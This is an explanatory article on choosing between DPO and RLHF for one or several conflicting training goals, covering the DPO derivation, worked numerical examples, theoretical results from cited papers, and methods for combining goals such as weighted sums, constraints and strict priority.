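# Choosing between DPO and RLHF for a single goal or for several conflicting goals

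## The two training methods and the rule for choosing between them

Preference training adjusts a language model using judgments about which of two answers is better. It usually comes after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Two methods are widely used. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate reward model to score answers, then trains the language model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the judgments themselves, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to RLHF.

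Some practitioners use a rule of thumb to choose between DPO and RLHF. It says that DPO is enough for a developer who wants one thing, such as fewer harmful answers or a warmer tone, but that a developer whose goals conflict or have a fixed order of priority needs the reward models used in RLHF. Whether the rule is right depends on how each method uses judgments about answers, and the two methods have more in common than their names suggest.

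### From preference pairs to a reward model

Both methods use preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label for the better answer. In the standard pipeline, the SFT model writes both answers and a human labeller picks the better one. These comparisons are popular because, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, people often find them easier to provide than expert-written answers.

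A label records which answer won and nothing about the size of the win. To get from wins to scores, both methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that a labeller prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the winning answer, $y_l$ for the losing one and $r$ for the score. Then

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

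If two answers have equal scores, the labeller is equally likely to pick either one. In an exercise from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the answers have scores of 3.0 and 1.2, and the difference of 1.8 gives an 86% chance that the labeller picks the first. Scores of 103.0 and 101.2 would give the same 86%.

The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training makes the labels in the dataset as probable as possible by minimizing the average of the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Because each answer gets only one number, a standard reward model cannot record that an answer was better in one respect and worse in another.

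### The RLHF objective

In the second stage of RLHF the language model itself changes. Researchers call the model in training the policy, and write it $\pi$, because they treat it as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The aim is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

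averaged over prompts. The first term is the expected reward: the average score of the answers that the policy writes. The second is a price on change. Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved away from it. To compute the divergence, one samples answers from the policy, takes the logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes each answer than the reference model does, and averages. The setting β (beta) fixes the price.

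Rafailov and colleagues give two main reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it was trained on, so a policy that moves far from them will find answers that score higher than they deserve. Without the penalty, the policy may also collapse to a single high-scoring answer.

The policy produces text in discrete steps, so ordinary gradient methods cannot maximize this objective directly, and developers use reinforcement learning instead. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, the program subtracts β times the log-ratio for that answer, and an update makes better-than-expected answers more likely. PPO needs another network to estimate the expected score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) avoids this by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing each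 answer's score with the group's average. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used groups of four in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*.

Classic RLHF requires a lot of computing resources. It keeps four models in memory at once, while DPO keeps two, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

### How DPO follows from the same objective

The DPO loss comes out of the RLHF objective in four steps.

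First, the objective has a known best solution. For any scoring function $r$, the policy that maximizes expected reward minus the penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's score, then rescales by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. If one answer scores 0.1 more than another, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of about 2.7 when β = 0.1, but only 1.1 when β = 1. *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of Lambert's online book on RLHF, gives the short proof line by line. Rearranged, the objective amounts to minimizing the divergence between the policy and the distribution above, plus a term that the policy cannot affect. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero only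 when the two distributions are identical.

This formula is no use for training as it stands, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. So the second step turns it around and solves for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

An answer's score equals β times the logarithm of a ratio, the answer's probability under the best policy divided by its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

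Third, we substitute this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two scores. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so both scores contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and subtraction removes it along with the impossible sum. This loses nothing, because adding a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, as Rafailov and colleagues prove.

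Fourth, replace the ideal policy $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and choose it so that the labels in the dataset become as probable as possible. Write $\Delta(y)$ for an answer's log-ratio, which is how far its log-probability has moved from the reference model's:

$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big),$$

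averaged over the pairs. Set beside the reward model's loss, it is the same formula with β times a log-ratio where the score used to be. Lambert thinks people often miss this. DPO does learn a reward model, but an implicit one, and the network that holds it is the policy itself. The absence of a *separate* reward model therefore cannot, on its own, explain why DPO should fail at conflicting goals.

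### One pair, worked through

In this example, β = 0.1. Before training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero. The margin, which is the expression inside σ, is therefore zero, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$.

Now suppose that after some training the policy's log-probability for the chosen answer stands 2 above the reference model's, and its log-probability for the rejected answer stands 3 below. The chosen answer has become about seven times likelier and the rejected one about twenty times less likely. The margin is

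$$0.1 \times \big(2 - (-3)\big) = 0.5,$$

σ(0.5) is 0.622, and the loss has fallen to $-\log 0.622 = 0.474$.

The pair also affects the model less than it did at the start, because the weight on its update has fallen from 0.5 to 0.378. This weight shrinks as the implicit reward favors the preferred answer more strongly, and it is above 0.5 when the reward ranks the two answers in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

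The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the chosen answer's log-probability had *fallen* by 1 and the rejected answer's by 6, the margin would still be 0.5 and the loss 0.474, but the policy would be less likely than before to write the answer the labeller preferred. Lambert reports that DPO often lowers both log-probabilities.

With β = 1 and the original changes of +2 and −3, the margin would be 5 and the loss 0.007. The pair would then cause little further change, which is how a high β keeps the policy close to the reference model. OpenAI's developer guide *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) gives a range of 0 to 2 for β on the company's platform, with values near 2 preserving existing behavior and values near 0 allowing large shifts.

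### Fixed-dataset and online DPO

Standard DPO uses a fixed dataset of preference pairs that developers collect once, and training then resembles ordinary supervised learning. In the original method, the reference model writes the answers, but Rafailov and colleagues expected most people to reuse public datasets. When the model that wrote the answers is unavailable, they first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers so that it starts near the text it will learn from.

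That mismatch can grow during training. As the policy changes, it may begin to write answers unlike any in the stored pairs, and a fixed dataset has no preference labels for those answers. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, proposed a remedy that keeps the DPO loss. At each step, their method samples two answers from the current policy, asks another language model which is better, and trains on the resulting pair. It uses a model as the judge because, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), human labels at that pace would cost too much. This method is called online DPO, and answers sampled from the policy as it trains are called on-policy data.

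RLHF uses a separate reward model and trains on fresh answers, while fixed-dataset DPO does neither. Comparisons of "DPO and RLHF" often don't separate these two differences, so if RLHF performs better than fixed-dataset DPO, either might be the cause. Online DPO also trains on fresh answers but can work without a separate reward model. Raschka adds in *RLHF vs DPO* that fresh sampling doesn't guarantee an advantage, since its value depends on the quality of the reward model and the stability of the reinforcement learning.

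### One goal, conflicting goals, ranked goals

A single-axis goal is one you can judge by a single criterion. OpenAI illustrates DPO with a fictional company that wants a cheerful support assistant. If a customer asks when an order will arrive, the assistant might thank them warmly and ask for the order number, or it might curtly demand the number. The first reply is better because it is friendlier, and friendliness is the only criterion.

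Two goals conflict over a pair of answers when the better answer for one goal is the worse answer for the other. Suppose a user asks how to open the lock on a neighbor's door. An answer with working instructions is more helpful than a refusal, but also more harmful. Goals can also conflict over matters of taste. *Personalized Soups* (2023) gives the example of people who want concise, unpretentious answers and people who want informative, polite ones. The same two goals can conflict on some pairs of answers and not on others. When a user asks how to boil an egg, the more helpful answer is rarely the more harmful one.

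A preference hierarchy ranks the goals, so that a higher goal overrides a lower one. For example, the lock question could have a third answer that explains how to reach the neighbor or a locksmith. If safety ranks above helpfulness, that answer comes first, the bare refusal second and the instructions last. Helpfulness decides the order of the two safe answers, but the instructions rank below the refusal however detailed they are. A hierarchy is stricter than a weighted average, in which enough helpfulness could outweigh the harm.

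### A dataset that keeps two goals apart

Testing the rule requires data in which conflicts between the goals are visible. Much of the work uses PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset from Peking University described in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024). Its predecessor, *BeaverTails*, had already separated judgments of helpfulness from judgments of harmlessness.

PKU-SafeRLHF has 44,600 prompts, most of them written by models and many designed to draw unsafe answers. Fine-tuned models of the Llama family answered them, producing 265,000 question-answer pairs. A team of 28 annotators and an AI system jointly labeled each answer safe or unsafe, and sorted the unsafe ones into 19 categories of harm, from insults to cybercrime, and three levels of severity. Minor harm is short-lived and can be resolved without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and requires professionals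 or the authorities to step in. Severe harm often affects whole groups and lasts a long time.

In addition to these marks, annotators made 166,800 preference judgments in two forms. In the dual form, they compared two answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and could prefer a different answer each time. In the single form, they weighed both criteria themselves and gave one overall verdict.

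The safe-or-unsafe mark shows whether an individual answer is safe, which neither comparison does. The harmlessness comparison ranks one answer above the other even when both are unsafe. A hierarchy that puts safety first therefore requires the mark.

Researchers can build very different tests from PKU-SafeRLHF. *Suan* (2026), on safety training with DPO, uses an early release of about 27,000 samples and chooses preferred and rejected answers by their safe and unsafe labels alone, so safety is the only goal. *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (2025) starts from a release of 83,400 entries and keeps only benign ones on which the preference and safety objectives agree, with 6,226 used for training. This selection removes the conflict between the objectives before training begins. A good result on PKU-SafeRLHF is therefore little evidence about conflicting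 goals until the reader knows which labels were used.

Small models from 2024 or earlier wrote the answers, so the dataset is far from on-policy for a newer model.

### Who holds the rule

Guidance from OpenAI and Microsoft supports the first half of the rule. OpenAI lists DPO as good for subjective preferences such as tone and politeness, but as a poor choice for learning entirely new tasks or for tasks without a clear human preference. For complex, specialized tasks with measurable feedback, it recommends reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grader or reward model scores the model's own answers. Microsoft's documentation page *Direct preference optimization (preview)* also recommends DPO where no answer is clearly correct and preferences about tone, style or content matter, and describes it as lighter than RLHF and equally effective. On its developer blog, Microsoft (2026) lists brand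 voice and "Safety & Harmfulness Reduction" among the best uses of DPO.

None of this guidance bases the choice on the number of goals. OpenAI distinguishes matters of taste from tasks with a measurable result, and a preference about tone can involve three dimensions at once. Xiao and colleagues make a similar distinction in their research. They recommend DPO for well-defined tasks with "clear preference boundaries" and for tight budgets, and RLHF for open-ended tasks, long tasks and complex reasoning.

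Practitioners state the second half of the rule most plainly. *Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, an article on the technology publishing site HackerNoon, recommends RLHF with a standalone reward model when a developer must balance conflicting goals such as helpfulness, concision and harmlessness. It argues that a reward function can define such goals more precisely than DPO can. *DPO vs. RLHF*, from the data company Mercor, recommends RLHF in less specific terms, for "richer reward shaping" and more complex objectives, but concedes that benchmarks do not much favor either method.

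Researchers have said nearly the same thing. Raschka, who would usually start with SFT and DPO for a small project, finds RLHF more attractive when "several reward sources" justify the extra complexity. Li and colleagues at HydroX AI go further, writing that DPO still works on one scalar preference but runs into limits when preferences conflict. They argue for a reward model that scores politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety separately.

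But Li and colleagues make the same criticism of ordinary RLHF, which also tends to merge all preferences into one score. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise describes both RLHF and DPO as assuming a single objective, and *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) faults both for collapsing every preference into one reward signal. *Personalized Soups* criticizes only RLHF, arguing that a reward model trained on general feedback may in effect add up everything annotators tend to like, a sum that cannot represent people who want opposite things. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025), a paper on image generators, instead calls standard DPO "structurally limited to modeling a single reward axis" and overcomes the limit with a modified DPO that takes the verdict on each criterion as an extra input.

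These papers object to pooled labels, which mix judgments on several goals without marking which goal each one serves, and to anything else that reduces several goals to one verdict too early. They don't object to the training algorithm. The alternative is a separate signal for each goal, which can be a label set, a loss or a reward model. A developer can choose the algorithm and the signal independently, although the rule of thumb treats them as one decision. With PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, the single overall verdicts can train one reward model for RLHF or go straight into the DPO loss. The separate verdicts on helpfulness and harmlessness can train two reward models or supply two DPO losses. Even with separate reward models, the developer eventually has to combine the goals, because the reinforcement learning step needs one number for each answer. Li and colleagues average their four scores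 with equal weights.

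## When theory says the two methods give different results

The derivation of DPO from the RLHF objective assumes that the language model can represent the best policy and that there are enough labels to determine the right scores. When both assumptions hold, DPO and RLHF arrive at the same policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that either method can perform better when one or both assumptions fail.

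They define a policy's value as its score on the RLHF objective, computed using the true reward that generated the labels rather than a learned reward model.

### Unlimited data, limited models

A model class is the set of all functions a network can represent with some setting of its weights. A reward model class is too limited if it doesn't contain the true reward, and a policy class is too limited if it doesn't contain the best policy. Shi and colleagues isolate the effect of these limits by assuming that both methods have unlimited preference data and perfect optimization. Assuming perfect optimization slightly favors RLHF, since real reinforcement learning often falls short of the optimum.

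| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the best policy? | Which method has the higher value? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither: both reach the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Either can win |

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, dispute even the first row of the table. They argue that the two methods are equivalent only if the best policy favors the answers that people prefer, which it may not do when the reference model strongly favors the other answers. Suppose the preferred answer scores 0.2 higher, β is 0.1, and the reference model makes the other answer 20 times likelier. The score gap multiplies the preferred answer's odds by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4, so the best policy still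 writes the other answer about 2.7 times as often. They conclude that DPO and RLHF optimize different objectives in such cases.

That conclusion looks too strong. DPO's central substitution is an algebraic identity that holds whichever answer the best policy favors, so with unlimited labels DPO still reaches the policy RLHF aims for. But the example does show that this policy can be a poor one, and that the DPO loss can fall while the trained policy still favors the worse answer.

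### An example with three answers

Shi and colleagues use one small example to show how a limited policy hurts DPO and how a limited reward model hurts RLHF. A prompt has three possible answers, two equally good and one bad. Suppose the good answers are formal and casual, and the bad one is a clumsy mixture. The policy starts by giving each answer a third of the time, and training can change only one parameter, which shifts the policy between casual and formal. Raising it makes the formal answer more likely than the mixture and the casual answer less likely than the mixture, by equal factors. A large change in either direction makes the mixture rare, but it makes one of the good answers even rarer. This policy class is too limited because no value of the parameter makes the mixture rare while keeping both good answers common.

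In one version, the good answers score 12, the mixture scores 0, β is 1, and the policy can make one good answer at most about 55 times as likely as the other. RLHF learns these scores and moves the policy to that limit, favoring one good answer. This lowers the mixture's probability from 33% to 12% and raises the policy's value from 8 to about 9.9.

DPO leaves the policy midway between formal and casual. Pairs in which the formal answer beats the mixture push it toward formal, and pairs in which the casual answer beats the mixture push it equally hard toward casual. Labels comparing the two good answers split evenly, which also favors the middle. The policy keeps writing the mixture a third of the time, no matter how much better the other answers are.

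Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO gets stuck at the same point under a sampling scheme designed to bring it as close as possible to the RLHF objective, so fresh data alone doesn't always make up for a limited policy.

If the limits are swapped, the policy can assign any probabilities, but the reward model has only the single adjustable parameter. For the same reason as before, the reward model scores all three answers equally. RLHF then has no reward differences to optimize, so the policy stays at one third for each answer. DPO doesn't use the limited reward model, and its policy is free to fit the labels, so it gives the mixture a probability near zero.

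Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that the example is suspiciously symmetrical. They built a less balanced one in which DPO lowers the average reward. Three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy again has one adjustable parameter, which makes the first answer likelier only by making the second less likely, and vice versa. Nearly all the labelled pairs compare the first answer with the third. DPO fits those pairs by making the first answer likelier, which makes the second answer, the best of the three, less likely. With β = 10, the average reward falls from 1 to about 0.97. More labels in the same proportions wouldn't help, because a DPO policy that can't fit every comparison fits the frequent ones best. Gopalan and colleagues note that exact two-stage RLHF can never lower the average reward in this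 way.

### Which limit is more likely

Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely to be too limited than a reward model of the same size. A reward model scores a finished answer, while a policy writes one token at a time. The best policy weights each token by how well the answer would probably turn out if the reference model continued from there, so it has to represent a function of both the reward and the reference model's likely continuations, which is more complicated than the reward alone.

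Reward models are often smaller than the policies they train, though. OpenAI, for example, trained a 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. A small reward model may still be good enough, because its task is simpler than the policy's, but if it isn't, DPO has the advantage instead.

### When both models are too limited

In the hardest case, the reward class does not contain the true reward and the policy class does not contain the optimal policy. The result then depends mostly on whether RLHF's learned reward is better than the implicit reward in DPO's policy.

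If the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same scores, RLHF and DPO minimize the same loss over the same set of functions, so they learn the same reward and end with the same policy. Online DPO can do better than both in this case. Shi and colleagues show this with the dial again, now with scores of 24, 12 and 0. Under RLHF and fixed-dataset DPO, the dial stops partway because the pairs comparing the second answer with the third keep pulling it back, and the policy writes the best answer about 59% of the time. Online DPO draws its pairs from the current policy, which writes the second answer less and less. Those pairs become rare, so the dial goes to its limit, where the policy writes the best answer 87% of the time.

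In this comparison, RLHF trains its reward model once, on answers from the reference model. Online DPO does better because it keeps updating its implicit reward on the policy's current answers. The theorem doesn't cover a version of RLHF that also collects new labels and updates its reward model.

Shi and colleagues show that either method can do better when the reward model class and the policy class differ in how much they can represent. DPO can win even when the reward model is more expressive. In one constructed case, the reward model fits the labels better than the policy's implicit reward can, but it estimates the gap between good and bad answers at twice its true size. RLHF then moves the policy too far from the reference model, so DPO's policy has the higher value.

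### Limited data

Everything so far assumed unlimited labels. With a finite number, Shi and colleagues find an advantage for reward models even when both models are expressive enough. Their result uses three quantities:

- $d$ is the number of features that describe a token, which one can think of as the numbers in a network's last layer.
- $k$ is the number of those features that affect the true reward, assumed to be much smaller than $d$.
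- $n$ is the number of labelled preference pairs.

The error is the squared difference between the true score gap and the learned score gap, averaged over the pairs. Up to constant factors, it is of order

$$\frac{k \log d}{n}\ \text{ for reward learning} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d}{n}\ \text{ for DPO}.$$

Because few features matter, a reward model needs to estimate only $k$ weights, and the factor $\log d$ comes from having to find out which ones they are. DPO can't benefit in this way because a simple reward can lead to a complicated policy, which is also why policies are harder to fit in general. In the task that Shi and colleagues analyze, an answer has two tokens. The reward for the first token depends on $k$ features, but the best policy for choosing it also depends on the expected reward from the second token, which can depend on all $d$ features.

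With $d = 1000$, $k = 50$ and $n = 10{,}000$, reward learning has an error of about $50 \times \ln(1000) / 10{,}000 \approx 0.035$, ignoring constants, while DPO has an error of about $1000/10{,}000 = 0.1$. DPO would need about 29,000 pairs to reach 0.035. The choice of $k$ is realistic, since 50 is 5% of 1,000 and Shi and colleagues cite measurements on a reward model in which 4.2% to 7.5% of the features were enough.

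These figures overstate the theorem. Shi and colleagues' proof that DPO can do no better than order $d/n$ applies only when $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, which here means roughly a million pairs. At 10,000 pairs, DPO is guaranteed to achieve 0.1, and it might do better.

The figure for reward learning also depends on an estimator that allows at most $k$ nonzero weights, and finding the best such weights is impractical when $d$ is large. The practical alternative penalizes the total size of the weights, and its guarantee is $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. That is about 0.19 in this example, which is worse than the guarantee for DPO, and it is better than $d/n$ only with fewer than about 2,900 pairs. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither estimator, so its standard guarantee is also of order $d/n$. The proof also uses a specially built dataset and doesn't extend directly to answers of three or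 more tokens.

So the theorem shows how reward models could learn from fewer labels, but experiments are needed to test whether they do in practice. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports one such experiment, in which explicit preference models classified generated answers more accurately than DPO's implicit one and predicted probabilities closer to the true ones.

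### Tests on a small language model

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 question-answer samples from PKU-SafeRLHF. For the tests of model capacity, they treated the scores of an existing harmlessness reward model as the true reward, so they knew what each method was supposed to achieve. They ran every experiment with three random seeds.

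The limits came from freezing parts of the network. Training could change only the second half of a limited policy's layers. In a limited reward model, it could change only the last layer block and the final layer that outputs the score. The experiments compared RLHF with online DPO on 10,000 training prompts. For stability, the RLHF runs replaced PPO with a regression loss on pairs of newly generated answers.

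The results matched the theory. RLHF did better when the reward model was perfect and the policy was limited, and DPO did better when the reward model was limited and the policy was unrestricted. RLHF did worse when both were limited, which Shi and colleagues attribute to a reward model that was too weak.

They also ran the case with no limits, multiplying the reward by 0.4, 1 or 4. Their theory predicts that online DPO approximates the RLHF objective well when differences in reward are small and less well as they grow. As predicted, RLHF's advantage grew with the scale of the reward.

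To test the prediction about limited data, they trained on between 1,000 and 9,000 real preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, using either the "better" labels, which concern helpfulness, or the "safer" labels. Each run started from the same fine-tuned GPT-2 and trained either a DPO policy or a reward model. Every model reached at least 85% accuracy on its training pairs. As the number of pairs fell, the reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both types of label.

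This is useful support because the runs used ordinary reward models, not the theorem's special estimators. But the runs compared two ways of learning a reward and stopped before any reinforcement learning. A better reward model should help RLHF produce a better policy, but these runs didn't measure by how much. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, so the size of any gap may differ in larger models.

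### Solutions that DPO allows and PPO excludes

An earlier theorem concerns answers that are missing from the preference data. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) proved that every policy PPO can reach by optimizing a learned reward model also minimizes the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimize the DPO loss. The first half follows from the derivation of DPO. The implicit reward of PPO's policy matches the learned reward model, up to a constant for each prompt, so it fits the labels equally well.

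The counterexample for the second half has three answers and one preference pair, in which the labeller prefers the first answer to the second.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that DPO allows | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The policy from PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Write $a$ and $b$ for the probabilities that the policy gives to the first and second answers. The reference model treats the two alike, so its probabilities cancel and the DPO loss is

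$$\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

This loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive. The third answer doesn't appear in the formula. A policy that writes the third answer 90% of the time and the first answer otherwise therefore has the same loss as one that always writes the first, although no labeller saw the third answer and the reference model never writes it.

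PPO excludes the bad policy because it computes the divergence penalty on answers sampled from the policy, and an answer with zero probability under the reference model makes that penalty infinite. The reward model can also overrate the third answer, which has no labels, but the penalty keeps PPO from learning to produce that answer. In a toy experiment, Xu and colleagues also saw DPO raise the probability of unlabelled answers, in one instance from 0.11 to 0.23.

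This is consistent with the result that both methods reach the same policy, because that result requires enough labels to cover every answer. Here there is only one label, and there is an answer that nobody compared with any other.

The example is also extreme because real language models give almost every text some probability, which makes the penalty finite. If the reference model wrote the third answer once in a million times, a policy that wrote it 90% of the time would incur a penalty of about 1.4 points for each such answer at β = 0.1. If the reward model overrated the answer by much more than that, PPO could still train the policy to write it. The theorem also shows only that bad solutions exist, not how often training finds them.

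Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) object in *The Importance of Online Data* that the counterexample relies on arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward and on labellers who never disagree. They dropped both assumptions and still found a gap between the two methods. DPO is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the data cover every answer that any policy in the class might produce. RLHF needs coverage only for policies close to the reference model, because its penalty keeps the trained policy close to that model. Without full coverage, the divergence between a DPO policy and the reference model can be infinite, even though the formula behind DPO penalizes that divergence.

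Their remedy keeps the DPO loss on the stored pairs and adds a divergence penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled answers from the policy. This hybrid has no separate reward model, and it outperformed DPO on a summarization task and on general chat benchmarks. At least part of RLHF's protection against unseen answers therefore comes from sampling the policy during training, which a developer can add to DPO.

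### Where the number of goals could matter

These results depend on what the models can represent, how many labels there are, and which answers the labels cover, not on the number of goals. The true reward is a single number for each answer, and the proofs hold whether that number measures harmlessness alone or a weighted average of ten criteria. In the GPT-2 capacity tests, for example, the only goal was harmlessness, but RLHF did better or worse than DPO depending on which part of the system Shi and colleagues had restricted.

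Extra goals could still matter indirectly by changing one of the quantities that do appear. What follows is inference, because none of these papers tests it.

Adding goals would most plausibly change $k$, the number of features that affect the reward. Different goals probably depend on partly different features, so a combined reward for several goals would have a larger $k$. If each goal depends on 50 features of its own, with $d = 1000$ and $n = 10{,}000$ as before, reward learning has an error of 0.035 for one goal, 0.069 for two, and 0.104 for three, which is slightly more than the 0.1 for DPO. Goals that share features would raise $k$ more slowly. This particular advantage of reward models is therefore greatest for a simple goal and shrinks as goals are added, which is the opposite of what the rule of thumb would suggest. Separate reward models could each keep a small $k$, but each would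 need its own 10,000 labels to keep its error at 0.035.

A strict hierarchy that puts safety above helpfulness might favor RLHF. For a single score to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one, the gap between safe and unsafe answers has to exceed the whole range of helpfulness scores. This increases the scale of the reward, and in the GPT-2 tests RLHF's lead over online DPO grew with that scale. But the cause would be the size of the gap, so a single goal with very large differences in reward should have the same effect.

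More goals could also make the true reward too complicated for the reward model, which would help DPO, or make the best policy too complicated for the language model, which would help RLHF. The theory gives no reason to expect one more than the other.

Shi, Xu and Song and their colleagues all assume that the labels come from one true score through the Bradley-Terry model, but having several goals might break that assumption. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to DPO when no such score exists. Suppose labellers prefer answer A to B 70% of the time, and B to C 70% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model they must then prefer A to C about 84% of the time, because the score differences add up. If the real figure is 70%, no set of scores fits all three comparisons, even though the majority preferences still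 rank the answers A, B, C. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger network doesn't remove the error this mismatch causes.

A standard reward model also compares answers by score differences, so switching from DPO to RLHF wouldn't remove the misfit. Wills and colleagues cite research in which pooling preferences produces cycles, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Pooled labels for conflicting goals may break the score-difference assumption in the same way, in which case the problem would be in the data before either algorithm started training.

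## How several preferences become one training signal

A developer with several goals has to combine them into scores for RLHF or labels for DPO. Which answer ranks best can depend on which of the common methods the developer uses to combine them.

### Four rules for the same three answers

In the earlier example, a user asks how to open the lock on a neighbor's door. Suppose the developer has scores from 0 to 10 for three goals, and annotators have marked each answer safe or unsafe.

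| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Concision | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working instructions | 10 | 1 | 4 | No |
| How to reach the neighbor or a locksmith | 4 | 9 | 5 | Yes |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 10 | 10 | Yes |

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With weights of 0.5 for helpfulness, 0.3 for harmlessness and 0.2 for concision, the instructions total 6.1, the locksmith answer 5.7 and the refusal 5.0. The instructions win because their helpfulness makes up for their harm. Moving only 0.05 of the weight from helpfulness to harmlessness puts the locksmith answer first.

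A limit on average harm works differently. Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, gives the form that a method called Safe RLHF uses:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{helpful}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C_{\text{harmful}}] \le \epsilon.$$

Let harm be 10 minus the harmlessness score, and set the limit at 2. If we ignore concision and the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the best policy gives the locksmith answer seven times in eight and the instructions otherwise, for an average harm of exactly 2. The limit constrains only the average, so the policy still sometimes explains how to open the lock, although Paunova describes such limits as hard constraints that guarantee safety. In real training the average is over all prompts, so harmless answers about boiling eggs can offset a few dangerous ones.

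To enforce the limit, training maximizes a weighted sum, helpfulness minus λ times harm, and adjusts the weight λ as it goes, raising it whenever average harm is too high. In this example λ settles at 0.75, where the instructions and the locksmith answer both score 3.25.

Strict priority again ranks the locksmith answer, the most helpful safe one, ahead of the refusal and the instructions. Without the safe-or-unsafe marks, the developer would have to prioritize the harmlessness scores themselves. The refusal would then win 10 to 9, and helpfulness would matter only when two answers tied on harmlessness.

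In a majority vote, each goal counts as one vote on each pair of answers. The refusal beats both other answers on harmlessness and concision, so it wins each vote two to one. The locksmith answer beats the instructions by the same margin. This ranking is the reverse of the weighted sum's. The size of each lead doesn't affect the vote, so the refusal's one-point advantage in harmlessness counts as much as the locksmith answer's four-point advantage in helpfulness.

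### Pooling labels is not adding scores

A developer who wants a weighted sum might try to get it by mixing labels in the right proportions. Suppose answer A beats answer B by 5 points on helpfulness and loses by 2 on harmlessness, and the weights are 0.4 and 0.6. The weighted sum favors A:

$$0.4 \times 5 - 0.6 \times 2 = +0.8.$$

Now suppose the developer collects 40% of the labels from annotators who judge helpfulness and 60% from annotators who judge harmlessness, and pools them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a helpfulness label favors A with probability σ(5), or 99.3%, and a harmlessness label favors A with probability σ(−2), or 11.9%. The share of pooled labels that favor A is

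$$0.4 \times 0.993 + 0.6 \times 0.119 = 0.469.$$

A wins only 46.9% of the pooled labels, so B has the majority. If every annotator had judged by the weighted sum, A would have won σ(0.8) = 69.0% of the labels.

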